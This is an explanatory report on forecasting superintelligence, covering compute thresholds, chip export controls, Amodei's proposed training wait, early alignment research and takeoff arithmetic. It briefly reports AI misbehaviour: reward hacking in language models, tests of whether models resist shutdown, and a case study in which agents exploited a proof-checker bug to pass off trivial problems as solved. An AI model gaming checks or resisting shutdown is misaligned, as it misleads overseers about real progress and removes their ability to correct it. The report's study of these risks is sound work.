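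Legislators have partly allowed for this. The European Commission can change the threshold. It can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities are comparable to those of models above it. The EU rule therefore depends less on computing, but officials need another way, such as RAND's broad capacity for evaluation, to notice the model.

### Chip export controls

Export controls also rely on computing, but they restrict who can buy the hardware instead of regulating what developers train. The United States still allows Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China case by case. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, the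 next generation, for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet passed the package.

According to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips have already reached China despite the controls. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access, a way for foreign customers to use chips without importing them. When leaders in Congress moved to add the bills in July, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

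Export controls would still have some effect on routes that the training thresholds miss. A collective needs chips to run its agents, however small each model is. Emulation needs them too, and in Sandberg's model computing was often the last requirement to be met. But an 18-month ban would have little effect on a technology that is probably decades away. If neuroscience is the last requirement, a chip shortage would not delay the first emulation, but it would reduce the hardware overhang and so the number of emulations that could run at once.

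Chip controls would do least against biological enhancement or an AI method that needed few chips. They could even make such a method more likely, because developers who cannot buy enough chips have more reason to look for efficient methods.

### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that relies on an assumption about how AI will improve. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the risk of disaster depends on how people build AI and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and would let the government block dangerous models. He would also limit recursive improvement by making developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the next one. A government agency could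 make the wait much longer.

Amodei published this as an early outline for a law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says it was received coolly outside Anthropic. For now, Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own models. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company moved staff to security work during the delay, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

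The wait would probably slow progress by months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, where a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies repeatedly, but it is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In his first essay on the subject, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two.

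Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives similar estimates:

| Measure | Delay to AI that can fully automate AI research | Delay to AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These estimates come from the same group's modelling, so they are not independent confirmation. They also assume the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater abilities, so a developer might avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

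The same modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week training delay will hold back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research continued. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because six weeks can matter a lot to a company's market position and hardly change when the technology arrives.

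Critics mostly think the plan is too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared Amodei's approach to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving near a cliff in fog. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. Lifland supports waiting periods but would prefer to pause AI research and negotiate with China, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will require a slowdown of many years.

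The proposal targets the right process if AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, and METR's finding suggests that they already contribute a lot. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes full recursive improvement as possible but "not inevitable". The wait would have less effect if progress came mainly from larger training runs under human direction, and little effect if somebody found a better way to coordinate existing models or if a small company not covered by the rule discovered a new paradigm. It would not slow emulation or biological enhancement, except where AI was helping with the research.

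Amodei does not rely on this bet alone. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that he also supports the three chip bills. But those bills depend on computing, so his plan is still much stronger against the current paradigm than against any other. The plan's requirements for testing and inside evaluators would carry over more easily to a new kind of AI.

### Safety research that began early

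Researchers have faced the same choice between betting on one route and trying to cover them all. Paul Christiano argued for betting on one in his 2016 essay *Prosaic AI Alignment*. He thought people might build AGI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, perhaps by training large neural networks with methods like reinforcement learning. Nobody knew how to align such a system, and building one might not teach people how. Christiano thought the possibility of AGI arriving this way was serious enough to prioritize, though he did not claim to know it would. Assuming this route also let researchers test their ideas on existing systems.

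The best-known result came in 2017, when Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI from human preferences. People watched short video clips in pairs and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network learnt to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the AI to do what the network predicted people would prefer. A simulated robot learnt to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

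According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, this work carried over to language models remarkably well, even though they were still barely coherent in 2019. The method needs only outputs that people can compare, so it works on both text and backflips. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The method also helped make ChatGPT a successful product. Critics argue that it therefore sped up the race to build AI, while Christiano has defended the research as beneficial overall.

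Amodei traces his own safety work to 2016, when he, Christiano and four others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Many of its examples involved a cleaning robot, but one of its five problems, reward hacking, is now a familiar fault in language models, as Google's experiment with shortcuts showed. Another was how to supervise AI when checking its work takes a lot of time or money. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with language models that argued over questions about stories the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help from the models.

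Other parts of the paper have been less useful for language models. Researchers developed ways to penalise a robot for unwanted side effects, such as knocking over a vase, by comparing the state of the world with what it would have been if the robot had done nothing. That comparison is much harder to define for a model that gives advice.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried instead to find principles that would hold for any powerful agent. In 2015 Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues studied how to design an agent that would neither resist being switched off nor try to get itself switched off, and showed that several mathematical proposals failed. Developers cannot apply this mathematics directly to a language model, which has no written goal for them to edit. The question is still relevant, though, and researchers now test whether language models resist being shut down. In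 2024 the institute moved its main effort from technical research to policy and public communication.

So far, research that bet on neural networks has produced more practical methods than research meant to cover every design, partly because the bet was right. A fair comparison also has to include bets on other routes that have not yet succeeded, such as Eth's 2017 proposal to develop neural probes for emulation. If language models turn out not to lead to superintelligence, the institute's more general questions may become more useful again.

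By 2025 Google DeepMind had made a version of Christiano's bet its working assumption. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues at the company, sets out five assumptions:

- The current paradigm continues.
- AI progress does not stop at human level.
- The date of AGI is very uncertain, and it could plausibly arrive by 2030.
- AI may speed up AI research, which would speed up progress further.
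- Abilities do not jump suddenly without a large increase in computing or research effort.

Because the date is uncertain, the researchers favour safety measures that they can add quickly to existing training methods. That makes sense on a short timeline, but it ties much of the work to the current paradigm. The assumption that progress will come without sudden jumps matters for testing, because it lets researchers learn about dangerous systems by studying slightly weaker ones. If a new paradigm produced a sudden jump, developers might have no such system to study. Tomašev and colleagues, also at the company, have prepared for at least one alternative by designing safety proposals for collectives of agents.

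## Whether today's AI methods will be enough

Forecasters disagree most about the first of Google DeepMind's assumptions, that the current paradigm will continue. Sarma and colleagues call this arguably the central dispute in AGI forecasting and divide it into two questions: whether larger training runs will keep producing more capable systems and, if they do, whether those systems will ever reach general intelligence.

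### How far the answer moves the date

Two of RAND's three groups of forecasters disagree about whether today's AI methods will be enough. "Scaling maximalists", who think more computing and AI-assisted research will be enough, expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Paradigm shift advocates expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s if a few targeted inventions are enough, or in the 2050s or later if deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) has fundamental limits.

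The third group, "economic skeptics", may agree that AGI will come soon, but they are forecasting when it will transform the economy. They do not expect that until the 2040s or later, because companies have to reorganise, regulators have to give approval and workers may resist. American factories, for example, took two to four decades to become noticeably more productive after they began to adopt electricity. These forecasters can therefore change their minds about whether today's AI methods will be enough without changing their date.

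For everyone else, the expected date can shift by more than twenty years depending on whether present methods are enough. As an invented example, suppose AGI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving by 2035 if present methods are sufficient, 25 per cent if they need targeted inventions, and 5 per cent if they are fundamentally limited. Someone who gives these three possibilities 60, 30 and 10 per cent should put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 56 per cent. Someone who gives them 10, 30 and 60 per cent should put it at 18.5 per cent. Few other disagreements affect the forecast as much. For comparison, a large error in METR's estimates of how long its tasks take people would shift its trend by about four months.

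### The case that present methods suffice

Scaling laws are the main evidence that bigger models will keep improving. When developers multiply a model's training compute by a fixed factor, its prediction error falls by a fairly constant proportion, and researchers have seen this over several orders of magnitude of compute. Scaling maximalists see no reason in principle for the pattern to break at any particular size. However, the laws describe prediction error, and nobody knows how low it must be for a model to count as generally intelligent.

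Genewein and colleagues add a theoretical argument. A network that predicts text well has found patterns in it, which is a form of compression. AIXI, the mathematical ideal of a superintelligent agent, combines a perfect predictor with a planner. Training a huge predictor and then teaching it to make decisions could therefore roughly approximate that ideal. Genewein and colleagues find no fundamental theoretical obstacle to reaching superintelligence this way, but they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. AIXI needs an impossible amount of computing, so resembling it does not show that a practical version would need a feasible amount.

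Recent statements by people at AI companies are confident. *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, is subtitled "We're nowhere near the ceiling." Sarma and colleagues report that Amodei expects progress to be self-reinforcing, because models that can program and do research will help build better ones. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years.

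Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind with Hassabis, gives an even earlier date for a lower standard, "minimal AGI", by which he means a system that can do the kinds of thinking that people can typically do. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that he puts the chance of reaching it before 2028 at 65%, an estimate he called provisional.

AI company leaders' recent forecasts have been more accurate than critics might expect, given the companies' interest in sounding confident. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters, the public and most AI experts were too pessimistic. Events that the leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. If Hassabis's forecast slipped in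 the same proportion, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035, although a record on short forecasts is only a rough guide to longer ones.

Todd argued in March 2025 that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: initial training on data, reinforcement learning, more computing when answering, and software that lets models act as agents. All four were still working in October 2026.

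### The case for a new paradigm

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, thinks language models are a dead end. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes why he left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs. A world model predicts what will happen in an environment, including the results of the system's own actions. LeCun proposes a network that predicts an abstract description of what it will observe, so it does not have to get every word or pixel right.

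In Seoul in October, LeCun pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. According to IT之家's *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he thinks that language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, and that most of the real world is much harder to predict.

He also offers a calculation, which 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, sets out. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, at about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about two megabytes a second through the optic nerves:

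- Text: 30 trillion × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes
- Vision: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

LeCun estimates that the visual data a young child receives and the text used to train a large language model each come to roughly 100 terabytes, and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. But the calculation shows only that the two amounts are similar, and much of what a child sees is repetitive. People who are blind from birth receive almost none of this visual data and still develop human intelligence. The conclusion may be true, but developers already train their leading models on images as well as text.

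Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks AI should learn from its own experience and not from a fixed stock of human data. In a July speech in Shanghai, reported by 金 (2026) in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*, he argued that the human-data approach had reached its limit, because high-quality data is running out and a system trained to imitate people has no goal by which to judge its behaviour. Sarma and colleagues cite estimates that support his claim about data, projecting that language models will use up the good public text written by people some time between 2026 and 2032.

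In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence. He calls synthetic data, which AI systems generate to train other AI systems, "a big mistake". He and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. According to Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, the two founded Oak Lab in July to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, the power a brain uses.

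In Sutton's OaK ("options and knowledge") design, an agent would invent its own small problems. For each feature of its world that matters, the agent would learn a skill for bringing that feature about, then learn what tends to happen when it uses the skill. It could then plan in large steps, such as taking a job, rather than one movement at a time. 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, reports that Sutton admits nobody can build OaK yet.

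Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, argues that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit facts and rules. He thinks current AI is untrustworthy in many applications and improves mainly where a computer can check the answer.

LeCun and Sutton have companies to promote too, so neither side is disinterested. The dates they give are also closer to those of the AI companies than RAND's groups suggest:

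| Who and when | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields in one to two years | 2027 to early 2028 |
| Legg, November 2026 | 65 per cent chance of minimal AGI | Before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| LeCun, October 2024 | Human-level AI in "several years if not a decade", possibly much longer | By about 2034, or much later |
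| Sutton, July 2026 | AGI in 5, 10 or even 20 years | 2031 to 2046 |

Sutton's earliest date falls within the period when scaling maximalists expect AGI. Someone who thinks today's methods will fail can still expect AGI soon if they think a replacement is nearly ready.

### Evolving the paradigm or replacing it

Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that today's methods are not enough for human-level AGI. Legg co-wrote the paper, and if he shares that view, he must think researchers are fairly likely to find what is missing within about a year.

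The paper distinguishes evolutions of the current paradigm from paradigm shifts. The current method trains a large network on human-written text, refines it, and then freezes its parameters. Evolutions add to this method with improvements such as much longer working memory, learning that continues after release, and more reliable decisions in changing environments. Large groups of researchers are already working on all of these with the biggest models. A shift would be a larger change, such as a completely new architecture, hardware that imitates neurons, or reinforcement learning from the start instead of training on text.

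According to the paper, predicting true shifts and their effects is "near impossible". Forecasters can extrapolate scaling because it has a history, and they can follow the progress of an evolution because people are working on it in public. A shift is likely to come only after the existing approach stops improving, which has not happened yet. Nor can anyone describe an invention in enough detail to predict its date without first doing much of the work of inventing it. Forecasters can still estimate how often shifts happen, as Davidson did for major discoveries, but this gives a wide range of dates. Sutton, for example, gives a range of 5 to 20 years even for his own design.

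The boundary between a paradigm shift and an evolution of the current paradigm is unclear. Genewein and colleagues mention explicit world models as a possible shift, but also include world models in their account of how the current paradigm is evolving, so LeCun's programme could fit either category. Their test for an evolution depends partly on how many people are working on an approach at large scale, so an approach that began as a shift could count as an evolution once enough researchers adopt it.

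This also weakens RAND's middle category, "targeted innovations", which could take one year or fifteen, depending on how close existing research is to producing them. The paper attributes most past gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small improvements, with only a few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. That record supports forecasters who expect steady improvements to be enough, although small improvements may never add an ability that today's methods lack entirely.

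### The evidence in late 2026

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30 per cent. Alpöge and Claude solved one of those problems in November 2026 by proving the Riemann hypothesis. Only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035, according to Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

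Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it shows AGI has arrived, partly because a brilliant mathematician guided the work for months. He adds that Claude relied on Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and on a library of over two million lines of existing mathematics, whereas medicine and business have nothing similar. He compares the proof to the computer Deep Blue's victory over the world chess champion in 1997, which led to little else.

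VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) agrees that people still set the agenda and supply the first strategies. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers questions in medicine and law. Marcus also complained about the proof's length. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) puts it at 17 million lines of code, and *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that people find it almost unreadable. Michael Rubinstein has since used computer checks to confirm a version of only 76,000 lines.

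The proof is hard for Sutton to explain, because he said in July that AI systems could not discover knowledge independently. He could reply that Claude did not discover the proof independently, since Alpöge guided it, or that a proof checker provides the kind of feedback from experience that he recommends. LeCun's explanation that mathematics is a predictable sequence also seems unconvincing, since no existing text contained the proof.

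Marcus's account fits better. He predicted in 2024 that methods based on checking would help mathematics more than other fields. If both sides expected AI to excel at mathematics, further successes there are weak evidence for either side, although the speed of progress surprised almost everyone. Yudkowsky replies that the methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Present methods might then help to find their successor even if they are insufficient themselves. Sarma and colleagues describe some sceptics who deny this too, because they think a new paradigm needs conceptual leaps that current systems cannot reliably make.

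Humanity's Last Exam is a broader test, with difficult questions from experts in many academic fields. OpenAI's o1 model scored about 8 per cent in early 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro later reached 37 per cent, and Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 could use tools when it got that score, so part of the rise may come from better access to information. The questions also have settled answers, so a model could get full marks and still be bad at deciding what to investigate.

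ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing whether models can handle something new, because they must work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent, or 99 per cent with a new adapter between the model and the games, and it did better than people on 96 per cent of the levels. Marcus (2026), who has argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, was delighted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the model wrote itself compact symbolic descriptions of each game. He said the key question was how robust this ability is. The games are small and have definite rules, so the result weakens the claim that current systems cannot deal with novelty but does not show how well they would manage in a hospital or a new business.

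Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning among the remaining weaknesses. Developers normally freeze a model's parameters before releasing it. A model that spent six months in an accounts department could consult notes about its earlier work, but practice would not improve its underlying skills unless the developer trained it again. Further training can cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses old abilities as it gains new ones.

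Researchers disagree about how serious a problem forgetting is. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few of the least useful units in a network so that it can keep learning. Developers might also make notes and retraining good enough that the weakness hardly matters. If the fix can be added to a large language model, continual learning would build on today's methods, and a forecast that assumed a twenty-year delay for it would predict superintelligence far too late.

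### Whether reasoning models were a new route

Whether a development in AI counts as a paradigm shift depends on how forecasters define the paradigm. Reasoning models are an example. They reason in writing before they answer, a skill that developers improve by reinforcement learning. Genewein and colleagues count them as part of the current paradigm, but also report that the later stages of training have begun to use as much computing as the initial training on text, or more. A forecaster who in 2021 defined the paradigm as predicting the next word at ever larger scale would have to call that a shift, while one who defined it as training large neural networks would not.

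For forecasting dates, reasoning models roughly continued the earlier trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments that much more reinforcement learning would make progress in 2025 very fast. Instead, progress on software tasks was perhaps 50 per cent faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. A forecaster who extended the existing trend without knowing about the new method would have predicted slightly slower progress than occurred, but would not have been badly wrong.

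The change mattered more for safety, because it gave overseers reasoning they could read. A detail of the route that matters little to a forecast can therefore be important to someone designing safeguards.

Without an agreed definition, both sides can claim the same success. If OpenAI builds AGI from a neural network that writes symbolic models of the world, both would agree on when it arrived, but scaling maximalists could say that deep learning was sufficient, and Marcus could say that it succeeded by adopting his proposal.

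### Brain emulation, interfaces and genetics

Routes outside AI are much further behind. Emulating a brain starts with a connectome, a map of its neurons and the connections between them. Biologists published one for a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and an international team published one for an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons, in 2024. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly's map into a simple computer model that correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes and trigger feeding. In 2025 another group published a detailed map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain.

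A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 620,000 times as many as the fly's. The number of neurons in the largest complete map doubled about every 4.3 years between 1986 and 2024, and at that rate a complete human map would be finished in about 2107. That trend is unreliable because it rests on only two maps, and software now does most of the tracing that people used to do by hand, so the human map could come much earlier. But a map does not show how strong each connection is or how it changes with learning. Nearly four decades after the worm's map appeared, researchers still had no emulation that reproduced the worm's full range of behaviour.

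Brain interfaces have made impressive progress as medical devices. In 2023 two teams in California reported implants that turned the brain activity of paralysed people into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. These implants restore a lost ability, but a healthy person would communicate more slowly through one than by talking, and none of them has made anyone more intelligent.

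Genetic enhancement has begun in a weak form. Several companies have offered to rank embryos by predicted intelligence. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring embryo would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. Better predictions and selection over several generations of cells in a laboratory could raise that figure greatly, but the benefits would be delayed until the children grew up.

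Any of these routes could come first only if AI stalls for decades, which is possible if deep learning has fundamental limits. In Sandberg's model, emulation could plausibly arrive in the 2050s, and the most sceptical advocates of a paradigm shift do not expect AGI before then. A lasting international ban on advanced AI would have a similar effect, unless governments also banned emulation. Otherwise, AI would probably bring these technologies closer by speeding up neuroscience and genetics, but not enough for them to overtake AI.

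### Observations that would settle the matter

RAND's proposed test of training runs costing $10 billion or more may be close. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) repeats a report that the Claude 5.5 family cost that much to develop, although that figure covers several models and probably many training runs. Sarma and colleagues would look for reliable results on unfamiliar reasoning problems, questions about cause and effect, and long tasks with many steps. They admit that nobody yet knows how to design a test that reliably distinguishes real generalisation from clever recombination of training examples.

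A model that learnt a new job over several months without its developer retraining it, and kept its other skills, would remove the best-known weakness. LeCun's argument would be much weaker if a system built around a language model learnt to drive an unfamiliar vehicle after a few hours of practice. Marcus's would be weaker if AI began to make discoveries in fields where checking an answer takes years or depends on judgement. At the end of 2024, he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage chose ten tasks for a bet, and in early September 2026 Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of them. One task was to turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and AI has since become very good at this.

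Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein test": train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be strong evidence that present methods can produce new scientific ideas, but failure would be harder to interpret. People had written far less by 1911 than a modern model is trained on, so the model might fail for lack of data.

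Evidence against present methods would build up more slowly, because one disappointing model might just have had a faulty training run. The case for a fundamental limit would be strong if several companies each spent ten times as much on computing, used the best known additions for memory and learning, and saw no improvement on unfamiliar problems. Sutton could keep his forecast in that case, but scaling maximalists would have to push theirs back by decades.

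## Whether the pace beyond human level depends on the route

Knowing whether today's methods are enough to reach human-level AI would help forecast when it arrives, but superintelligence would come only after a further period, the takeoff, of unknown length. The route may matter more during the takeoff than before it. Until AI reaches human level, people direct the research on every route, and several routes benefit from the same trends, such as cheaper computing. Once AI systems can do the research, the pace depends on whichever inputs they cannot increase quickly, which might be chips on one route and laboratory experiments on another.

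Forecasters also have no past takeoff to learn from. Two of them could agree that human-level AI will arrive in 2030 and still disagree by decades about when superintelligence will arrive.

### Four routes beyond human level

Scaling is the only one of the four processes described by Genewein and colleagues that a forecaster can fit to historical data. They multiply three annual growth rates:

- Computing per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades.
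- Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for the last decade.
- Better algorithms have made the same computing about 3 times as effective each year.

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

The paper conservatively rounds this down to tenfold growth in effective compute a year. At that rate, effective compute doubles every 3.6 months and grows a thousandfold in three years. A newer estimate puts algorithmic progress at sixfold a year, which would raise the total to 22.5-fold. If spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still increase effective compute fourfold a year by the paper's cautious estimate, and the thousandfold gain would take five years. At that slower rate, computing work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

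The main uncertainty about scaling is how much ability the extra computing adds. If every tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount of ability, exponential growth in computing produces only linear progress, but if ability grows in proportion to computing, progress is exponential too. In computer chess, at least, faster hardware was no substitute for better software.

More computing power also makes it possible to run more copies of a system. No single copy becomes cleverer, but a large collective might achieve what none of its members could. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of AI systems in operation could grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a company able to run 1,000 human-level systems could run nearly 16 million three years later.

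Apart from the hazards of such collectives, the main uncertainty is how well their members would work together. An AI chief executive could in principle talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management than a human one. But human organisations benefit from members who know different things, and copies of one model may not have that advantage. A collective would probably help most with work that divides easily, such as screening a million possible drugs, and least with a problem that needs one difficult idea.

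A paradigm shift could supply that idea, but nobody can predict when one will come or how much difference it will make. Such a shift might greatly reduce the data or electricity that AI needs. If there is a hardware overhang, a single discovery could cause a sudden jump in capability.

Recursive improvement could work in three ways. AI systems can design better AI systems and chips. They can also produce the data that trains their successors, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by learning from its own games. Finally, a group of AI systems can specialise, which frees resources for more specialisation. Genewein and colleagues note that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for food. The main uncertainty is whether the gains would accelerate or die away.

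These processes can reinforce one another. More computing lets a company run more AI researchers, who may find a new paradigm. That paradigm may make each system cheaper to run, which would allow a larger collective. Superintelligence may therefore not have a single route at this stage. A setback to one process can also slow others, since a shortage of chips would slow the AI researchers as well as the training runs.

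### What could slow each route

Genewein and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks and treat the importance of each as an open question. Five of them would affect the routes differently:

| Bottleneck | Routes it would slow most | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little good training data | Scaling | Simulations, and data that AI systems generate |
| Too little money, energy or hardware | Scaling and collectives | Income from AI; greater efficiency |
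| Research getting harder | Paradigm shifts and recursive improvement | More and better AI researchers |
| No reliable way to evaluate superhuman work | Recursive improvement and collectives | Using AI to help with the evaluation |
| Deliberate slowdown | Whichever routes the rules cover | Competition between companies and countries |

Amodei's proposed wait, for example, would mainly slow recursive improvement.

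The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from computer chips. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Training that many people takes a long time. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months, or after about two years if its spending did not grow. Those AI researchers would still have to wait for their experiments, and a chip factory takes years to build.

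A system cannot keep improving itself without a way to tell improvements from mistakes. In a 2026 case study that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually boycotted the conference, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Anyone who trusted the checker would have mistaken the cheating for rapid progress in mathematics.

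### The arithmetic of recursive improvement

Suppose that the first doubling of capability takes six months, and that each later doubling takes s times as long as the one before. Capability here has to mean something that can double, such as effective compute. Ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand and take:

Months = 6 × (1 + s + s² + … + s⁹) = 6 × (1 − s¹⁰) / (1 − s)

At a constant pace, s is 1 and the total is simply 10 × 6 = 60 months. Small changes in s make a large difference:

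| Length of each doubling compared with the last (s) | Time for three doublings | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15 months | 27 months | 0.8 months |
| 1 | 18 months | 60 months | 6 months |
| 1.1 | 20 months | 96 months | 14 months |

When s is 0.8, the total stays below 30 months no matter how many doublings are added. Taken literally, the formula implies that capability would become infinite within that time. This is physically impossible, so s must eventually rise, and the formula is useful only until it does.

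The fast and slow cases differ by nearly six years after ten doublings but by only about five months after three. A forecaster would therefore need very precise measurements to tell them apart early. Ten doublings is only an example, since no one knows how many separate human-level AI from superintelligence.

### What decides the ratio

Two effects pull s in opposite directions. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each doubling takes more research than the last. But each doubling also gives them better AI to do the research with. If every doubling needs d times as much research as the one before, and also doubles the speed of research, then:

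s = d / 2

Progress accelerates if d is below 2 and slows if it is above 2. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson express the same condition using r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency each time the total amount of research doubles. Since d = 2^(1/r), progress accelerates when r is above 1.

In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated what would happen once AI could do all the research on AI software. They used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. In the six-month example, the median gives an s of 0.89, and ten doublings take 38 months. Ten doublings take 15 months at the top of the range, while at the bottom the fourth doubling alone takes 11 years.

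Their own model is more realistic because it lets r fall as software approaches its limits. They concluded that there was about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten would. These figures depend heavily on the inputs they chose, and their range for r includes values that would lead to rapid acceleration and values that would lead to an early stall.

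Experiments are a further complication, since researchers need computing to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses a simple model of this:

Software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If the computing for experiments stays fixed, doubling the labour makes progress only 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. Suppose each doubling of capability needs 1.6 times as much research as the last. If the speed of research doubles each time, each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last (s = 1.6 ÷ 2 = 0.8). If only the labour doubles, each takes 1.09 times as long (s = 1.6 ÷ 1.46 = 1.09). Ten doublings take 27 months in the first case and nearly eight years in the second, although AI improves as a researcher by the same amount at every step in both cases.

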